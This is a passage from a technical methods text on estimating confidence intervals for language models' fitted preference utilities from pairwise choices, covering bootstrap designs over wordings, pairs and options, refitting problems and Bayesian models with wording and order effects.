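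Redrawing completions within each chosen wording would count decoding noise twice, because the share under each wording comes from only ten completions and so already contains that noise. Engineers at the job site Indeed tested this in a simulation of a model that sorts inputs into four categories and is right 70% of the time. With 200 inputs and five runs of each, redrawing whole inputs gave 95% intervals that covered the true accuracy in 95.2% of 2,000 simulated studies. Redrawing inputs and then runs within them raised coverage to 98.9% and made the intervals 31% wider.

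The simulation suits this question but exaggerates the penalty, because differences between inputs made up only 2.5% of the variance of a single answer, whereas differences between wordings make up 47% in the invented case. In the invented case, the second stage would raise the standard error from 0.089 to 0.094, which matches the small-sample correction only because two errors cancel. Since the simulation never used fewer than 100 inputs, its good coverage figures don't carry over to ten wordings. Field and Welsh (2007), who worked with far fewer groups, reportedly found that redrawing whole groups consistently understated the variance.

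### Pairs

The invented study has only one pair, so resampling pairs would return a share of 80% every time. An analyst can resample pairs when a study fits utilities to many options. The analyst draws as many pairs as the study contains, with replacement, keeps all the completions for each, and refits the utilities. A typical bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the pairs and counts some others more than once.

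Redrawing pairs captures a source of variation that redrawing completions misses. An option might do better against foods than its utility predicts and worse against jobs, so its fitted utility would depend on which options it was compared with. If the model's choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, every pair would be consistent with the same utilities, apart from decoding noise. Redrawing pairs shows how much the fitted utility depends on the choice of pairs, while holding the options and wordings fixed. The target is the utility the researcher would have found by comparing every possible pair under the same wordings.

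Resampling pairs works only if they are roughly a random sample. The pairs that Mazeika and colleagues chose in rounds are not, because different early answers in a repeat of the study would lead to different later pairs. Resampling the finished list doesn't reproduce that variation. Leaving out pairs can also disconnect the comparison graph, a refitting problem covered in the next section.

Resampling pairs is a worse choice when the claim is about a kind of option. Suppose a researcher compares 50 tasks in all 1,225 pairs to test whether the model avoids longer tasks. If one long task is unusually attractive for some other reason, that shifts the results of all 49 of its pairs in its favor. Resampling pairs treats this as 49 pieces of evidence when it is closer to one.

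Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, describe the same problem in research on wars, where a change of leader in one country affects its relations with every other country. They simulated data in which each member of a pair had a hidden trait that affected the outcome. Standard errors that ignored the shared members were far too small. A formula that allows any two pairs with a common member to be correlated worked well, provided there were about 50 to 100 members. So the researcher with 1,225 pairs has a sample of 50, which is just large enough to trust the formula. The problem is less serious for the utility of a single task, because the fitted utility already accounts for most of what makes that task unusual.

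### Options

The analyst can account for the choice of tasks by resampling the options. A comparison stays in the bootstrap sample if both of its options are drawn, and it gets more weight if either is drawn more than once.

*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test whether changing a model's beliefs damages its preferences. One way to change a model's beliefs is to train the finished chat model on invented documents. The paper instead proposes *grafting*, which means training an earlier version of the model on those documents and adding the resulting change in weights to the finished model. The researchers collected 12,500 comparisons among 500 items and fitted a Thurstonian model with the same choice noise for every item. They computed |2p − 1| for each of the 124,750 possible pairs, where p is the fitted probability of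 choosing one item over the other. The average, called μ-decisiveness, is 0 for a model that is indifferent between all items and 1 for a model that always chooses the same item from any given pair. A pair with p = 0.8 scores 0.6.

Qwen3-14B scored 65.3 before any training (scores are multiplied by 100). Averaged over four trained behaviours, its score fell to 33.4 with direct training and to 44.5 with grafting. To compute the intervals, Nutter and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of items, refitting the utilities and recomputing the score for each sample. The advantage of grafting was statistically significant for all four behaviours.

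Options are a sensible unit to resample because these 500 items stand for the many things a model might have preferences about, and another list would have given a somewhat different score. An interval should allow for that. Resampling options assumes that the items are a random sample from some larger population, which is doubtful for a list that people compiled by hand. Nutter and colleagues state this assumption, and add that their intervals do not cover variation between training runs or correct for order effects. They also take the adaptively chosen comparisons as given. If a second training run on the same documents would have produced a score five points lower, resampling the items would not reveal it.

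Resampling options makes little sense for the utility of a single option. A researcher who wants the utility of "You receive a kayak" isn't using the kayak to represent options in general. The kayak would be missing from 37% of bootstrap samples, which would therefore give it no utility. In the others, its utility would shift partly because the rest of the list had changed. If the utilities have to sum to zero, a sample with many pleasant items lowers the kayak's utility even though no choice involving it has changed. With only the two options of the invented case, half of all bootstrap samples would contain X twice or Y twice, leaving nothing to compare. The analyst should keep the options fixed and resample wordings or completions, depending on the target.

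### Using the same draws for two models

Nutter and colleagues gave every model the same 1,000 samples of items. This *pairing* matters whenever the claim is about a difference between models. An item list with many close calls lowers the scores of all models together, so the difference between two scores varies less than either score. In general,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and separate draws for each model lose the last term.

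The same applies to wordings. Suppose a second model answers the ten wordings of the invented study and picks X 9, 9, 8, 7, 3, 8, 9, 1, 7 and 9 times, 70 in all. The first model's share is 10 percentage points higher. If the analyst redraws wordings separately for each model, the standard error of this difference is 12 points, and the models appear indistinguishable. But both models pick X less often under the fifth and eighth wordings, and the second model doesn't pick X more often than the first under any wording. If the analyst uses the same redrawn wordings for both models, the standard error is 2 points. Ten wordings are still few, but the difference is now much larger than its standard error.

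Indeed used paired draws to compare two prompting styles on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Qwen 3 8B answered 90.5% of the maths questions correctly when told to reason step by step and 91.5% when told to answer directly. The paired interval for the difference of −1.0 points runs from −1.6 to −0.4. Pairing cancels only the variation that two models share. Decoding noise is independent between models, so it remains. If wordings affect the two models in unrelated ways, paired and separate draws give about the same interval.

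### When every wording meets every pair

Many studies need an interval that covers new wordings and new pairs at once. *Crossed* data, like those of Chawla and colleagues or Blumer and colleagues, form a table with a row for each wording and a column for each pair. An unusual wording or pair can affect every cell in its row or column.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model picks the cheaper of two products. With P wordings, Q pairs and one order-balanced result in each cell, the variance of the overall average is

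s_w²/P + s_p²/Q + s_e²/(PQ)

where s_w² is the variance between wordings, s_p² the variance between pairs, and s_e² whatever remains within the cells. Redrawing single cells gives roughly (s_w² + s_p² + s_e²)/(PQ) instead, as if every cell had its own wording and its own pair. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, shows how bad this can get with 100 million film ratings from Netflix. Because popular films have so many ratings, redrawing single ratings understates the part of the variance that comes from films by a factor of about 56,000.

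Owen's alternative is to draw rows and columns separately, each with replacement, and keep the cells where they meet. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains the counting for an experiment in which participants respond to words. If a participant is drawn twice and a word three times, each of their shared observations counts six times. A combination with no data stays empty. Likewise, the analyst keeps all the completions in a drawn cell and doesn't redraw them separately.

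The variance from this two-way bootstrap is approximately the true variance plus twice the variance from redrawing single cells. For example, with 50 wordings, 200 pairs and invented variance components of 0.01 for wordings, 0.04 for pairs and 0.10 for the remainder, the true standard error of the average is 0.020. Redrawing single cells gives 0.004, about a fifth of that, while two-way resampling gives 0.021. The small excess is acceptable because two-way resampling doesn't require estimating the components.

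Two-way resampling overstates the variance more when wordings and pairs contribute little to it. If they contributed nothing, the estimated variance would be triple the true variance, and intervals would be 73% too wide. Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, show that with a third crossed factor, such as the system prompt, the method can multiply the residual variance by seven. They still prefer it to ignoring a factor. In their data on 18 million Facebook comments, the intervals widened considerably when they accounted for the web page under discussion as well as the people involved.

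As Owen recounts, Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap from a very broad class gives an unbiased variance estimate for crossed data, even for a simple average over a complete table. The analyst can subtract twice the single-cell variance from the two-way variance, which recovers 0.020 in the example above, but the result can be negative with small samples.

*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the two-way bootstrap is valid in large samples for averages and for nonlinear estimates, which include many fitted parameters. However, the overall average may not follow a normal distribution, even in large samples, when wordings and pairs interact but their separate effects cancel. For example, a wording that stresses safety might favour the cheaper product in half of the pairs and the more expensive one in the other half, so that averages for each wording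 and each pair show nothing unusual. *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* (Menzel, 2017) proves that no single method can be reliable in all such cases, and offers a conservative procedure. *On Using The Two-Way Cluster-Robust Standard Errors* (2023) argues that normal distributions are nevertheless typical under two-way clustering. A more immediate problem for preference studies is that these results assume many wordings as well as many pairs.

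The study by Chawla and colleagues used four wordings, which allow only 35 different bootstrap samples. On average, one draw in 64 repeats a single wording four times. A researcher with so few wordings would do better to keep them fixed, resample only the pairs or options, and limit the claim to those wordings.

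## Refitting the utilities and checking the bootstrap's coverage

With two options, a bootstrap sample gives a new share of X, and the log-odds of that share are the new utility difference. With hundreds of options, each bootstrap sample requires refitting all the utilities, and some of those fits fail.

### The procedure

For a study with many options, the analyst works through six steps:

1. Draw the resampling units with replacement, keeping the two orders of the options balanced.
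2. Rebuild the comparison graph from the drawn units. Each link carries the number of choices for either option, so a unit that comes up three times adds its choices three times.
3. Fit the utilities to this weighted graph, with the same choice model and settings as in the original fit.
4. Put the new utilities on the same scale as the original ones.
5. Store all the utilities, and all the differences that the study reports.
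6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 many times. For each stored quantity, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

The analyst has to repeat every calculation that used the data for each resample, because the intervals leave out uncertainty in anything held fixed. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) resampled simulated participants and refitted its choice models each time, but kept each participant's "feeling function", estimated from an earlier set of ratings, fixed. Its intervals therefore leave out the uncertainty in those functions, as the paper acknowledges. The fitting method of Mazeika and colleagues carries a similar risk in its optional last step, which adds "pseudolabels" and fits the model again. Pseudolabels are invented results for untested pairs where the fitted model's predictions are confident. If they stay fixed across resamples, they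 count as real observations that never vary, and the intervals come out too narrow.

Invalid answers can also distort the intervals. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts an answer that could not be parsed as half a vote for each option. Suppose 20 completions contain 12 choices of X, two of Y and six invalid answers, so the share of X is 75%. Resampling the 20 completions gives a standard error of 0.075. Converting them into 15 votes for X and five for Y, then resampling those votes, gives 0.097, which is too large. Half votes can bias the estimates too. In *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) simulated people who judge image quality and may answer "no preference". Splitting those votes equally narrowed the intervals but made the estimated differences consistently too small.

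Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk usually draw more than 500 resamples, Nutter and colleagues drew 1,000, and *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* used 2,000. If the refitted values follow a bell curve, each end of a 95% percentile interval has a random error of about 2.67/√B standard errors, where B is the number of resamples. The error is 0.12 standard errors with 500 resamples, 0.08 with 1,000 and 0.03 with 10,000. In the invented case, with whole wordings as the resampling unit, the ends would move by about 0.05 between runs of 1,000 resamples. This hardly matters for an interval of ±1.10 unless one end is close to zero.

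Estimating very small p-values takes more resamples. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* reports p < 0.001 when none of its 2,000 resamples crossed the value expected under the null hypothesis. But if the long-run crossing rate were 1 in 1,000, a set of 2,000 resamples would still contain no crossing 14% of the time.

Percentile intervals assume that the refitted values are centred on the original estimate. Bradley Efron's *bias-corrected* interval adjusts for a shift. The analyst finds the share of refits below the original estimate, converts it to a z-value z₀, and uses the percentiles Φ(2z₀ − 1.96) and Φ(2z₀ + 1.96) instead of 2.5% and 97.5%. In the invented case, 47% of the refits fall below the estimate (counting ties as half), so the correction uses the 1.8th and 96.6th percentiles. The interval for the share of X barely changes, from 60–95% to 59–95%. If only 40%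 of refits fell below the estimate, the correction would use the 0.7th and 92.7th percentiles. It would also need more resamples, since few refits lie beyond the 0.7th percentile. The BCa interval, which also corrects for skewness, can need more resamples for the same reason. Neither version helps when the refits leave out a source of variation.

### Putting every refit on the same scale

Refits are comparable only if they share a zero point, and fixing one option at zero passes its uncertainty to all the others. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk give an example with three options. A difference of 1 on their scale means that people choose the better option 75% of the time. With the first option fixed at zero, the variances of the other two are 0.431 and 0.683, and their covariance is 0.486. From these numbers we can work out the standard errors under the other convention, in which the utilities sum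 to zero:

| Quantity | Standard error, first option fixed at zero | Standard error, utilities sum to zero |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 0 | 0.48 |
| Second option | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Third option | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Third minus second | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The first option appears to be known perfectly in the first column but is the most uncertain in the second. Combining the first column's standard errors of 0.66 and 0.83 as if they were independent would give a standard error of 1.06 for the difference between the second and third options, nearly three times the correct value. The two utilities rise and fall together because both are measured from the first option. Storing the differences in step 5 avoids this mistake.

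The sum-to-zero convention is the better default for a chart of single utilities. Fang and colleagues cite a recommendation to use it because it minimises the variance, and in the table it reduces the sum of the three variances from 1.11 to 0.42. However, it also makes each utility depend on the other items in the list.

A Thurstonian fit with a separate sigma for each option also needs a fixed unit, such as an average log sigma of zero. Dividing the utilities by their standard deviation in every refit instead would remove real uncertainty. With two options, X would always get 1 and Y would get −1, whether the model picked X 60% or 95% of the time, and the interval would have no width.

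### Unanimous choices

If X is chosen over Y ten times out of ten, those choices alone imply an infinite utility difference, because a larger difference always fits slightly better. In a study with many options, other comparisons can keep the difference finite, for example if X sometimes loses to a third option that sometimes loses to Y. Ford proved in 1957, as Fang and colleagues recount, that the Bradley-Terry utilities are finite and unique if and only if the options cannot be split into two groups where no option in one ever beats an option in the other. A single option that loses every comparison violates this condition.

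If the model picks X over Y in all ten trials, every bootstrap resample is identical, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty. Yet if Y's true share were 26%, the model would still pick X ten times in a row 5% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper bound on Y's share is therefore 26%, and the utility difference could be anything above 1.05. If the model picked X in all 20 of 20 trials, the upper bound on Y's share would be 14%.

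Nearly unanimous data cause a different problem. If the model picked X in nine of ten choices, 35% of bootstrap samples contain only choices of X, and the utility difference fitted to those samples is infinite. The correct percentile interval runs from 0.85 to infinity. If the analyst discards the infinite refits as errors, the interval ends at the original estimate, running from 0.85 to 2.20. Fitting software may stop at some large number instead of reporting infinity, which can hide the problem. The analyst can still compute percentiles if the infinite values are kept, but those values make averages and standard deviations unusable.

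Unanimous pairs also stretch the whole scale. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated 1,000 experiments with options spaced two units apart, so that people would choose the better of two neighbours 91% of the time. On average, the fitted utilities were too far apart, but leaving out the unanimous pairs made them too close together.

The usual remedy is a penalty on large utilities, which has the same effect as a prior in a Bayesian model. A simple version adds one imaginary choice of each option. Nine choices against one become ten against two, so the estimate falls from 2.20 to 1.61, and the standard error from the formula falls from 1.05 to 0.77. The interval is narrower only because of the choices the analyst added. Ten choices against none become 11 against one, which gives a finite estimate of 2.40. But every bootstrap sample also gives 2.40, so the bootstrap interval still has zero width.

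A strong penalty can make the intervals much narrower while moving the estimates further from the true values. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found this with a penalty that assumes the utilities come from a normal distribution. Their own milder penalty reduced the error, especially with few observers. A bootstrap can't show whether a penalty has reduced or increased the error, because it measures how much the shrunken estimates vary, not how far they are from the true values.

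For a unanimous pair in a large study, the analyst can draw new completions from the fitted probabilities instead of resampling the old ones. The pair's fitted probability is usually below 100% because the fit also uses other comparisons, so the simulated choices vary. This *parametric bootstrap* relies on the choice model being right, and it includes variation between wordings only if the analyst adds it to the simulation.

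### Resampled graphs that fall apart

Bootstrap samples of pairs can leave out comparisons needed to keep the comparison graph connected. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk show that comparing only neighbouring options can be efficient when the researcher knows the rough order in advance. Five options then need four pairs instead of ten. Their bootstrap resamples people, each of whom judged all the pairs, so the graph stays connected. If the analyst resampled the four pairs instead, only 9% of bootstrap samples would contain all four, and the other 91% would have no data on at least one utility difference.

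Larger graphs can have the same problem. If each of 500 options appears in five pairs, a bootstrap sample of the pairs leaves, on average, three or four options with no comparisons. With about 36 pairs per option, as in *Utility Engineering*, this practically never happens.

Discarding the broken samples biases the result towards samples that include the weak links. A better method, the *Bayesian bootstrap*, gives each pair a random weight from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and refits the utilities with these weights. Every pair keeps some weight, so a connected graph stays connected, and the refitted utilities are finite if the original ones were. The same method works with a random weight for each wording.

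### Choice noise without a limit

Separate sigmas can also let a fitted utility grow without limit. Suppose option Z wins about 60% of its comparisons against each of three opponents, which have utilities of −1, 0 and 1 and sigmas of 1. Giving Z a utility of 25 and a sigma of 100 produces predicted win rates of 60.3%, 59.9% and 59.5%. A utility of 250 and a sigma of 1,000 fit about equally well. Only the ratio of Z's utility to its sigma matters here, so an interval for the utility could be very wide even though Z's choice rates are well known.

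At the other extreme, a sigma can shrink to zero, where the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable because the estimate can't go any lower. Even if the fit to the original data reaches neither extreme, fits to some bootstrap samples may, especially for options with few comparisons. The analyst can limit the sigmas or make them all equal, then check whether the conclusions change. In such cases, intervals on predicted choice rates are much more stable than intervals on utilities.

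### Pairs chosen during the study

Mazeika and colleagues choose most of their pairs while the study is running. They start with a random set of pairs in which every option has the same number of opponents, and fit utilities to the answers. In each later round, they query a random batch of untested pairs whose options have similar fitted utilities and few earlier comparisons. If there are too few such pairs, they add random ones. They then fit the utilities again. For the same number of queries, this method gave more accurate predictions than choosing pairs at random. Pairs with similar utilities provide more information, and the answers to them are less likely to be unanimous.

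The standard theory doesn't cover this design because, as Fang and colleagues point out, analysts usually assume that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the utilities. The fit can still be sound, because the model's answers to a chosen pair are new data and the usual likelihood applies. But the intervals are a problem, because a repeat of the study would produce a different graph.

For example, the kayak might win a few early comparisons by luck. The algorithm would then compare it with more attractive outcomes. If a single set of utilities explains all the choices, these later comparisons correct the early error. But if the kayak does unusually well against expensive gifts, its final utility depends on how many of them the algorithm compares it with.

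A bootstrap with fixed pairs misses the variation that comes from selecting which pairs to compare. To include it, the analyst can treat the fitted utilities as the truth and simulate the entire study, from the random starting graph to the last round, without querying the language model again. With fewer options, a researcher can avoid the problem by testing every pair, as *How AI Systems Think About Education* did.

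### Standard errors from a formula

Refitting a large model thousands of times is slow, but formulas offer a quick check. In a Bradley-Terry model, n comparisons of a pair with choice probability p contribute n × p × (1 − p) to the *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely the data determine the utilities. Fang and colleagues describe the information for all options as a weighted graph of the comparisons, where each link's weight is its pair's contribution. If each link is treated as an electrical conductor with conductance equal to its weight, the variance of the estimated difference between two options' utilities is the resistance between them.

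In the invented case, 100 comparisons at 80% give an information of 16 and a standard error of 0.25 for the utility difference between X and Y. If we add an option Z with a utility halfway between theirs and compare it 72 times with each, the model picks X over Z two times in three, and Z over Y equally often, so each new link also has an information of 16. The variances of the two links add, so the route through Z contributes an information of 8. The total is then 24, and the standard error falls to 1/√24 = 0.20.

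These calculations assume independent completions. The *sandwich estimator* drops that assumption by measuring how much the choices vary between units. For one pair, the variance is B/A², where A is the Fisher information and B is the sum, over wordings, of the squared difference between the actual and expected number of choices of X. With eight choices of X expected under each wording, B is 80, so the standard error is √80/16 = 0.56. This matches the bootstrap of whole wordings, and the correction for ten wordings raises it to 0.59. Treating each completion as its own unit makes B equal to 16 and gives 0.25 again. Like the bootstrap, the sandwich estimator is unreliable with few wordings.

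Fisher information also sets a minimum standard error, which readers can use to check published intervals. Since p × (1 − p) is never more than 1/4, an option compared n times has Fisher information of at most n/4. Its standard error is therefore at least 2/√n, even if we know the other options' utilities exactly.

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark that ranks language models and people by their replies in emotional support conversations, uses √(1/n) as the standard error, which is half of this minimum. The benchmark weights each comparison from 1 to 5 by how strongly the judge preferred the winner, but the weights don't justify the smaller value. With an average weight of 4, the formula would be correct if each comparison counted as four independent ones, but a strong preference is still only one judgment. In large samples, no set of weights brings the standard error against a known opponent below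 2/√n, and unequal weights usually raise it.

The difference is large enough to affect the top of the leaderboard. *HEART* converts utilities to Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. GPT-5 leads Polaris 4.0 by 7.8 points. If the study's 42,000 comparisons were spread evenly over the 18 entries, the formula would give this lead a standard error of 3.6 points, making it statistically significant. With independent judgments and evenly matched replies throughout, the standard error is at least 7.0 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. *HEART* also mentions bootstrap intervals for its rankings. Its bootstraps resample whole conversations, which is a better method because several judgments share each conversation.

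### Checking coverage by simulation

An analyst can test whether an interval works by using it on simulated data with a known answer. The analyst chooses true utilities, draws a random shift in the utilities for each wording, and simulates the completions. The analyst then runs the whole procedure, including the selection of pairs, and records whether the interval contains the true value. The true value has to be the quantity the study estimates, so if the study pools choices across wordings, the analyst should calculate the true value by pooling choices over a very large number of simulated wordings.

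Suppose a model always picks X under 80% of all possible wordings and always picks Y under the other 20%, so the true share of X is 80%. A study draws ten wordings at random and samples ten completions for each. If the analyst resamples all 100 completions together, the interval contains 80% only when the model picks Y under exactly two of the ten wordings, which happens in 30% of studies. Resampling whole wordings raises the coverage to 89%. Nearly all the remaining failures occur in studies where the model picks X under all ten wordings.

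Less extreme cases need a simulation. With 1,000 simulated studies, the estimated coverage has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. At 1,000 resamples per study, the simulation takes a million refits, so it makes sense to start with a small set of options. The analyst should also try several sizes of wording effect.

In a related check, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated 10,000 experiments with five options of known quality to find how wide the intervals should be. They then bootstrapped 50 simulated experiments for each number of observers. The average bootstrap interval was very close to the correct width, but individual intervals were often too wide or too narrow, especially with few observers. They conclude that we should "have limited confidence even in the confidence intervals".

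This result supports the bootstrap only under favourable conditions. The simulated observers differed only by random noise, so none had lasting tastes of their own. Such tastes would have the same effect as wordings that favour Y. A correct average width also doesn't guarantee correct coverage, since an interval of the right width can be in the wrong place. *Louis Leon Thurstone in Monte Carlo* (Montag, 2003) found that the number of options and the number of observations predict the error well, which lets researchers calculate intervals without a bootstrap. But it also simulated independent responses, and answers that share a wording aren't independent.

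### When no utility scale fits

Fitting software returns utilities even when the choices go in a circle. Suppose a model picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each 80% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair. More data would narrow the intervals around a difference of zero, even though the model picks one option 80% of the time in every pair.

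Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, define the target of a fit in such cases as the utilities that would best approximate the true choice probabilities given unlimited data. An interval can cover these utilities correctly, but they depend on the study's design. If the researcher compares X with Y ten times as often as the other two pairs, the best-fitting difference between X and Y rises from zero to 1.13. The fit then ranks Z between X and Y, although the model prefers Z to X and Y to Z.

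Makur and Singh also propose a test of whether any set of utilities fits. It compares the distance between the observed choice rates and those of the best-fitting model with the 95th percentile of distances in simulated data. When a study tests every pair, the smallest detectable misfit is proportional to 1/√(nk), for n options and k comparisons per pair. With 50 options and 20 comparisons per pair, it is about three percentage points multiplied by an unknown constant. A large study can therefore reject a model whose errors are too small to matter in practice.

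The test assumes independent comparisons and pairs fixed in advance, so it doesn't directly apply to the adaptive design of *Utility Engineering*. It also covers only models with the same noise for every option, so a rejection would not rule out a model that gives each option its own sigma.

Chawla and colleagues tested sets of three options, so they didn't have to assume a particular curve relating utilities to choice rates. Chance alone produces some violations of their rule, so they simulated 1,000 datasets from a chooser with one consistent ranking and compared the average size of the violations in the simulated and observed data. The violations remained when they repeated the test separately for each prompt and order of the options, so mixing different wordings can't fully explain the inconsistency.

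If a test finds a serious misfit, the researcher can still report utilities as a summary, as long as they also report which pairs the study compared and how often. For a pair that matters to the conclusions, it is safer to compare the two options directly and compute an interval for the share of choices each one receives, since this doesn't require a utility scale.

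## Fitting a Bayesian model with wording and pair effects

A Bayesian analysis can include the sources of variation in the choice model, with separate terms for wordings, pairs and orders. The analyst then has to specify distributions for those terms, including the terms for wordings nobody has tried.

### A prior on the utilities

The simplest version adds one assumption to Bradley-Terry. Before seeing any choices, the analyst treats each utility as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ:

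u(i) ~ Normal(0, τ²)

choices of i over j ~ Binomial(n, p), where log-odds(p) = u(i) − u(j)

Multiplying this prior by the probability of the observed choices gives the posterior, up to a constant. The prior makes huge utilities improbable, so the posterior stays finite even when a model picks X ten times out of ten. But ten unanimous choices can hardly distinguish a 98% preference from a 99.99% one, so the width of the prior largely determines the result:

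| Prior standard deviation τ | Posterior mean of the difference | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.8 to 4.1 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 1.6 to 10.5 |

With 80 choices of X out of 100, the same change of prior moves the estimate by only about 0.04.

In a study with many options, the analyst can estimate τ along with the utilities, because the data show how widely the utilities are spread. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) do this in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* by giving τ a half-t prior, which allows occasional large values. With only X and Y, there is a single utility difference, which gives almost no information about τ.

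The shape of the prior also matters. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (Caron and Doucet, 2010) gives each strength λ = exp(u) a gamma prior with shape a and rate b. For two options and a = 1, this makes every choice probability between 0 and 1 equally likely in advance, but the prior on each utility is lopsided. With a = b = 1, a utility below −3 has a prior probability of 5%, while a utility above 3 has a probability of about two in a billion. Jayasinghe and colleagues recount two requirements from earlier work on Bradley-Terry priors: swapping wins and losses should make no difference, and dropping an option should not change the prior for the rest. Independent normal priors meet both requirements, but some mathematically convenient alternatives don't.

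### Adding wordings, pairs and order

So far the model assumes that X beats Y with the same probability under every wording. A fuller model for the choice between options i and j under wording w is

log-odds(i over j) = u(i) − u(j) + a(w) − a(w) + b(i,w) − b(j,w) + c(i,j) ± g

The term a(w) raises or lowers every option's utility under wording w. It appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels and cannot be estimated from the data. The variation between wordings comes from b(i,w), which describes how much wording w favours option i in particular. The pair effect c(i,j) allows an option to do better against one opponent than its utility predicts. The order effect g is added when i comes first and subtracted when j does.

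The b and c terms are *random effects*. The analyst gives each group of them a normal distribution with mean 0 and estimates its standard deviation from the data. If wordings barely matter, that standard deviation comes out small and the model shrinks all the b terms towards zero. Different designs can estimate different terms:

| Effect | Data needed | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, common to all options | No data can show it | Cancels |
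| Wording by option | Several wordings, each used for several pairs | Only the difference between X's and Y's effects is visible |
| Pair | More pairs than it takes to connect the graph, with repeated choices for each | Merges with the utility difference |
| Order | Both orders, with the order recorded for each choice | Can be estimated if the researcher kept separate counts |

Chawla and colleagues present every pair under four wordings and in both orders, so their design can in principle estimate the last three. With repeated completions in each cell, the model could also include a term for wordings that affect only one pair. With a single pair, as in the invented case, that term can't be distinguished from b(X,w) − b(Y,w).

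Modelling the order of the options can recover a preference that averaging hides. Caron and Doucet model home advantage in sport the same way, by multiplying the home side's strength by a factor θ, and g is the logarithm of θ. In the earlier example, the language model prefers X by 0.5 but adds 5 to whichever option is labelled "A". The log-odds of choosing X are 5.5 in one order and −4.5 in the other, and half their sum is 0.5. But the choices in each order are nearly unanimous, so estimating this preference with a standard error of 0.25 would take about 1,350 completions per order. The calculation also assumes that the bias is equally strong for every pair. If the language model chooses by the letter only when it is indifferent, as Mazeika and colleagues suggest, a constant g is the wrong correction.

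Prolific's *HUMAINE* leaderboard uses a model of this kind. People compared 27 language models, and Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, fitted utilities to 21,352 of their judgments. Each language model has a baseline utility plus adjustments for the judge's age, ethnicity and politics. These adjustments correspond to the b terms, with demographic groups in place of wordings. Prolific then weights the groups by their share of the census population. There is no census of wordings, so a researcher who wants an average over a population of wordings has to choose the weights and justify them.

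### What happens when the likelihood ignores wordings

With a flat prior on the probability of choosing X, the 100 completions give a posterior of Beta(81, 21). Its standard deviation is 0.040, the same as for a bootstrap that redraws all 100 completions together, but it should be about 0.094 to account for variation across the population of wordings. The credible interval is as overconfident as the interval from that bootstrap. In the earlier case where each wording always gets the same answer, the credible interval contains the true share in only 30% of studies.

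To fix this, we can give each wording its own probability, drawn from a Beta(α, β) distribution. This distribution has variance m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1), where m is its mean. The invented case has a mean of 0.80 and a wording component of 0.080, so α + β + 1 = 0.16/0.080 = 2, which gives Beta(0.8, 0.2).

This distribution is concentrated near 0 and 1. For 37% of wordings, the model picks X more than 99% of the time, and for 17% it favours Y. Only about a third of wordings have a probability of picking X between 10% and 90%. Repeated completions of a wording therefore mostly give the same answer, and ten of them provide little more information than one.

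If we fix α + β at 1 and put a flat prior on the average share, the 95% credible interval for the average runs from about 55% to 89%, or from 0.21 to 2.05 in utility. The symmetric bootstrap interval for whole wordings ran from 56% to 93%. The Bayesian interval is lower because the flat prior and the assumed Beta shape both pull the estimated average down, to about 74%. A full analysis would also treat α + β as unknown, which would normally widen the interval.

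### The typical wording and the pooled choices

The Beta distribution describes shares, whereas the equation with u, b and c works on log-odds. For normally distributed wording effects to give the same mean and variance of shares, they must have a standard deviation of 3.0, and the utility difference must be about 2.95, compared with only 1.39 when it is fitted to the pooled choices. With a difference of 2.95, the model would pick X 95% of the time at a typical wording, where the wording effect is zero.

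Both numbers describe the same choices, and they differ because the logistic curve isn't straight. A wording that adds 3 to the log-odds can raise X's share only from 95% to 99.7%, but a wording that subtracts 3 lowers it to 49%. Jayasinghe and colleagues use a standard approximation for averages of this kind (in their case over uncertainty about the utilities). With d for the difference at a typical wording and s for the standard deviation between wordings, it becomes

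pooled difference ≈ d / √(1 + πs²/8)

This gives 2.95/2.13 = 1.39. With s = 0.5 the two values would differ by only 5%, so the distinction matters mainly when wordings have large effects.

Whether a model includes wording effects can even change a ranking. Suppose a third option, Z, beats Y 88% of the time under every wording, a utility difference of 2.0. Z then ranks above X in the pooled choices but below X at a typical wording. An analyst who bootstraps a pooled fit and a colleague who reports u(X) − u(Y) from a model with wording effects can therefore disagree about the ranking without either having made a mistake.

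The analyst should convert the Bayesian results to the pooled scale before comparing the Bayesian and bootstrap intervals. For each posterior draw, the analyst simulates many new wordings, averages the choice probabilities over them and takes the log-odds of the average. The converted draws give an interval for the same quantity as the bootstrap that resamples whole wordings.

### Computing the posterior

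Most of these posteriors have no simple formula, so analysts draw a large sample from them by computer. *Gibbs sampling* updates one group of unknowns at a time while holding the others at their current values. The version by Caron and Doucet rests on a picture of two alarm clocks. Clock X rings at a random time with rate λ(X), clock Y with rate λ(Y), and the option whose clock rings first wins the comparison. Given the strengths, the total waiting time Z over all n comparisons of a pair follows a gamma distribution. Given the waiting times, each strength follows a gamma distribution as well. The sampler alternates between two steps:

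1. For each pair, draw Z from Gamma(n, λ(X) + λ(Y)).
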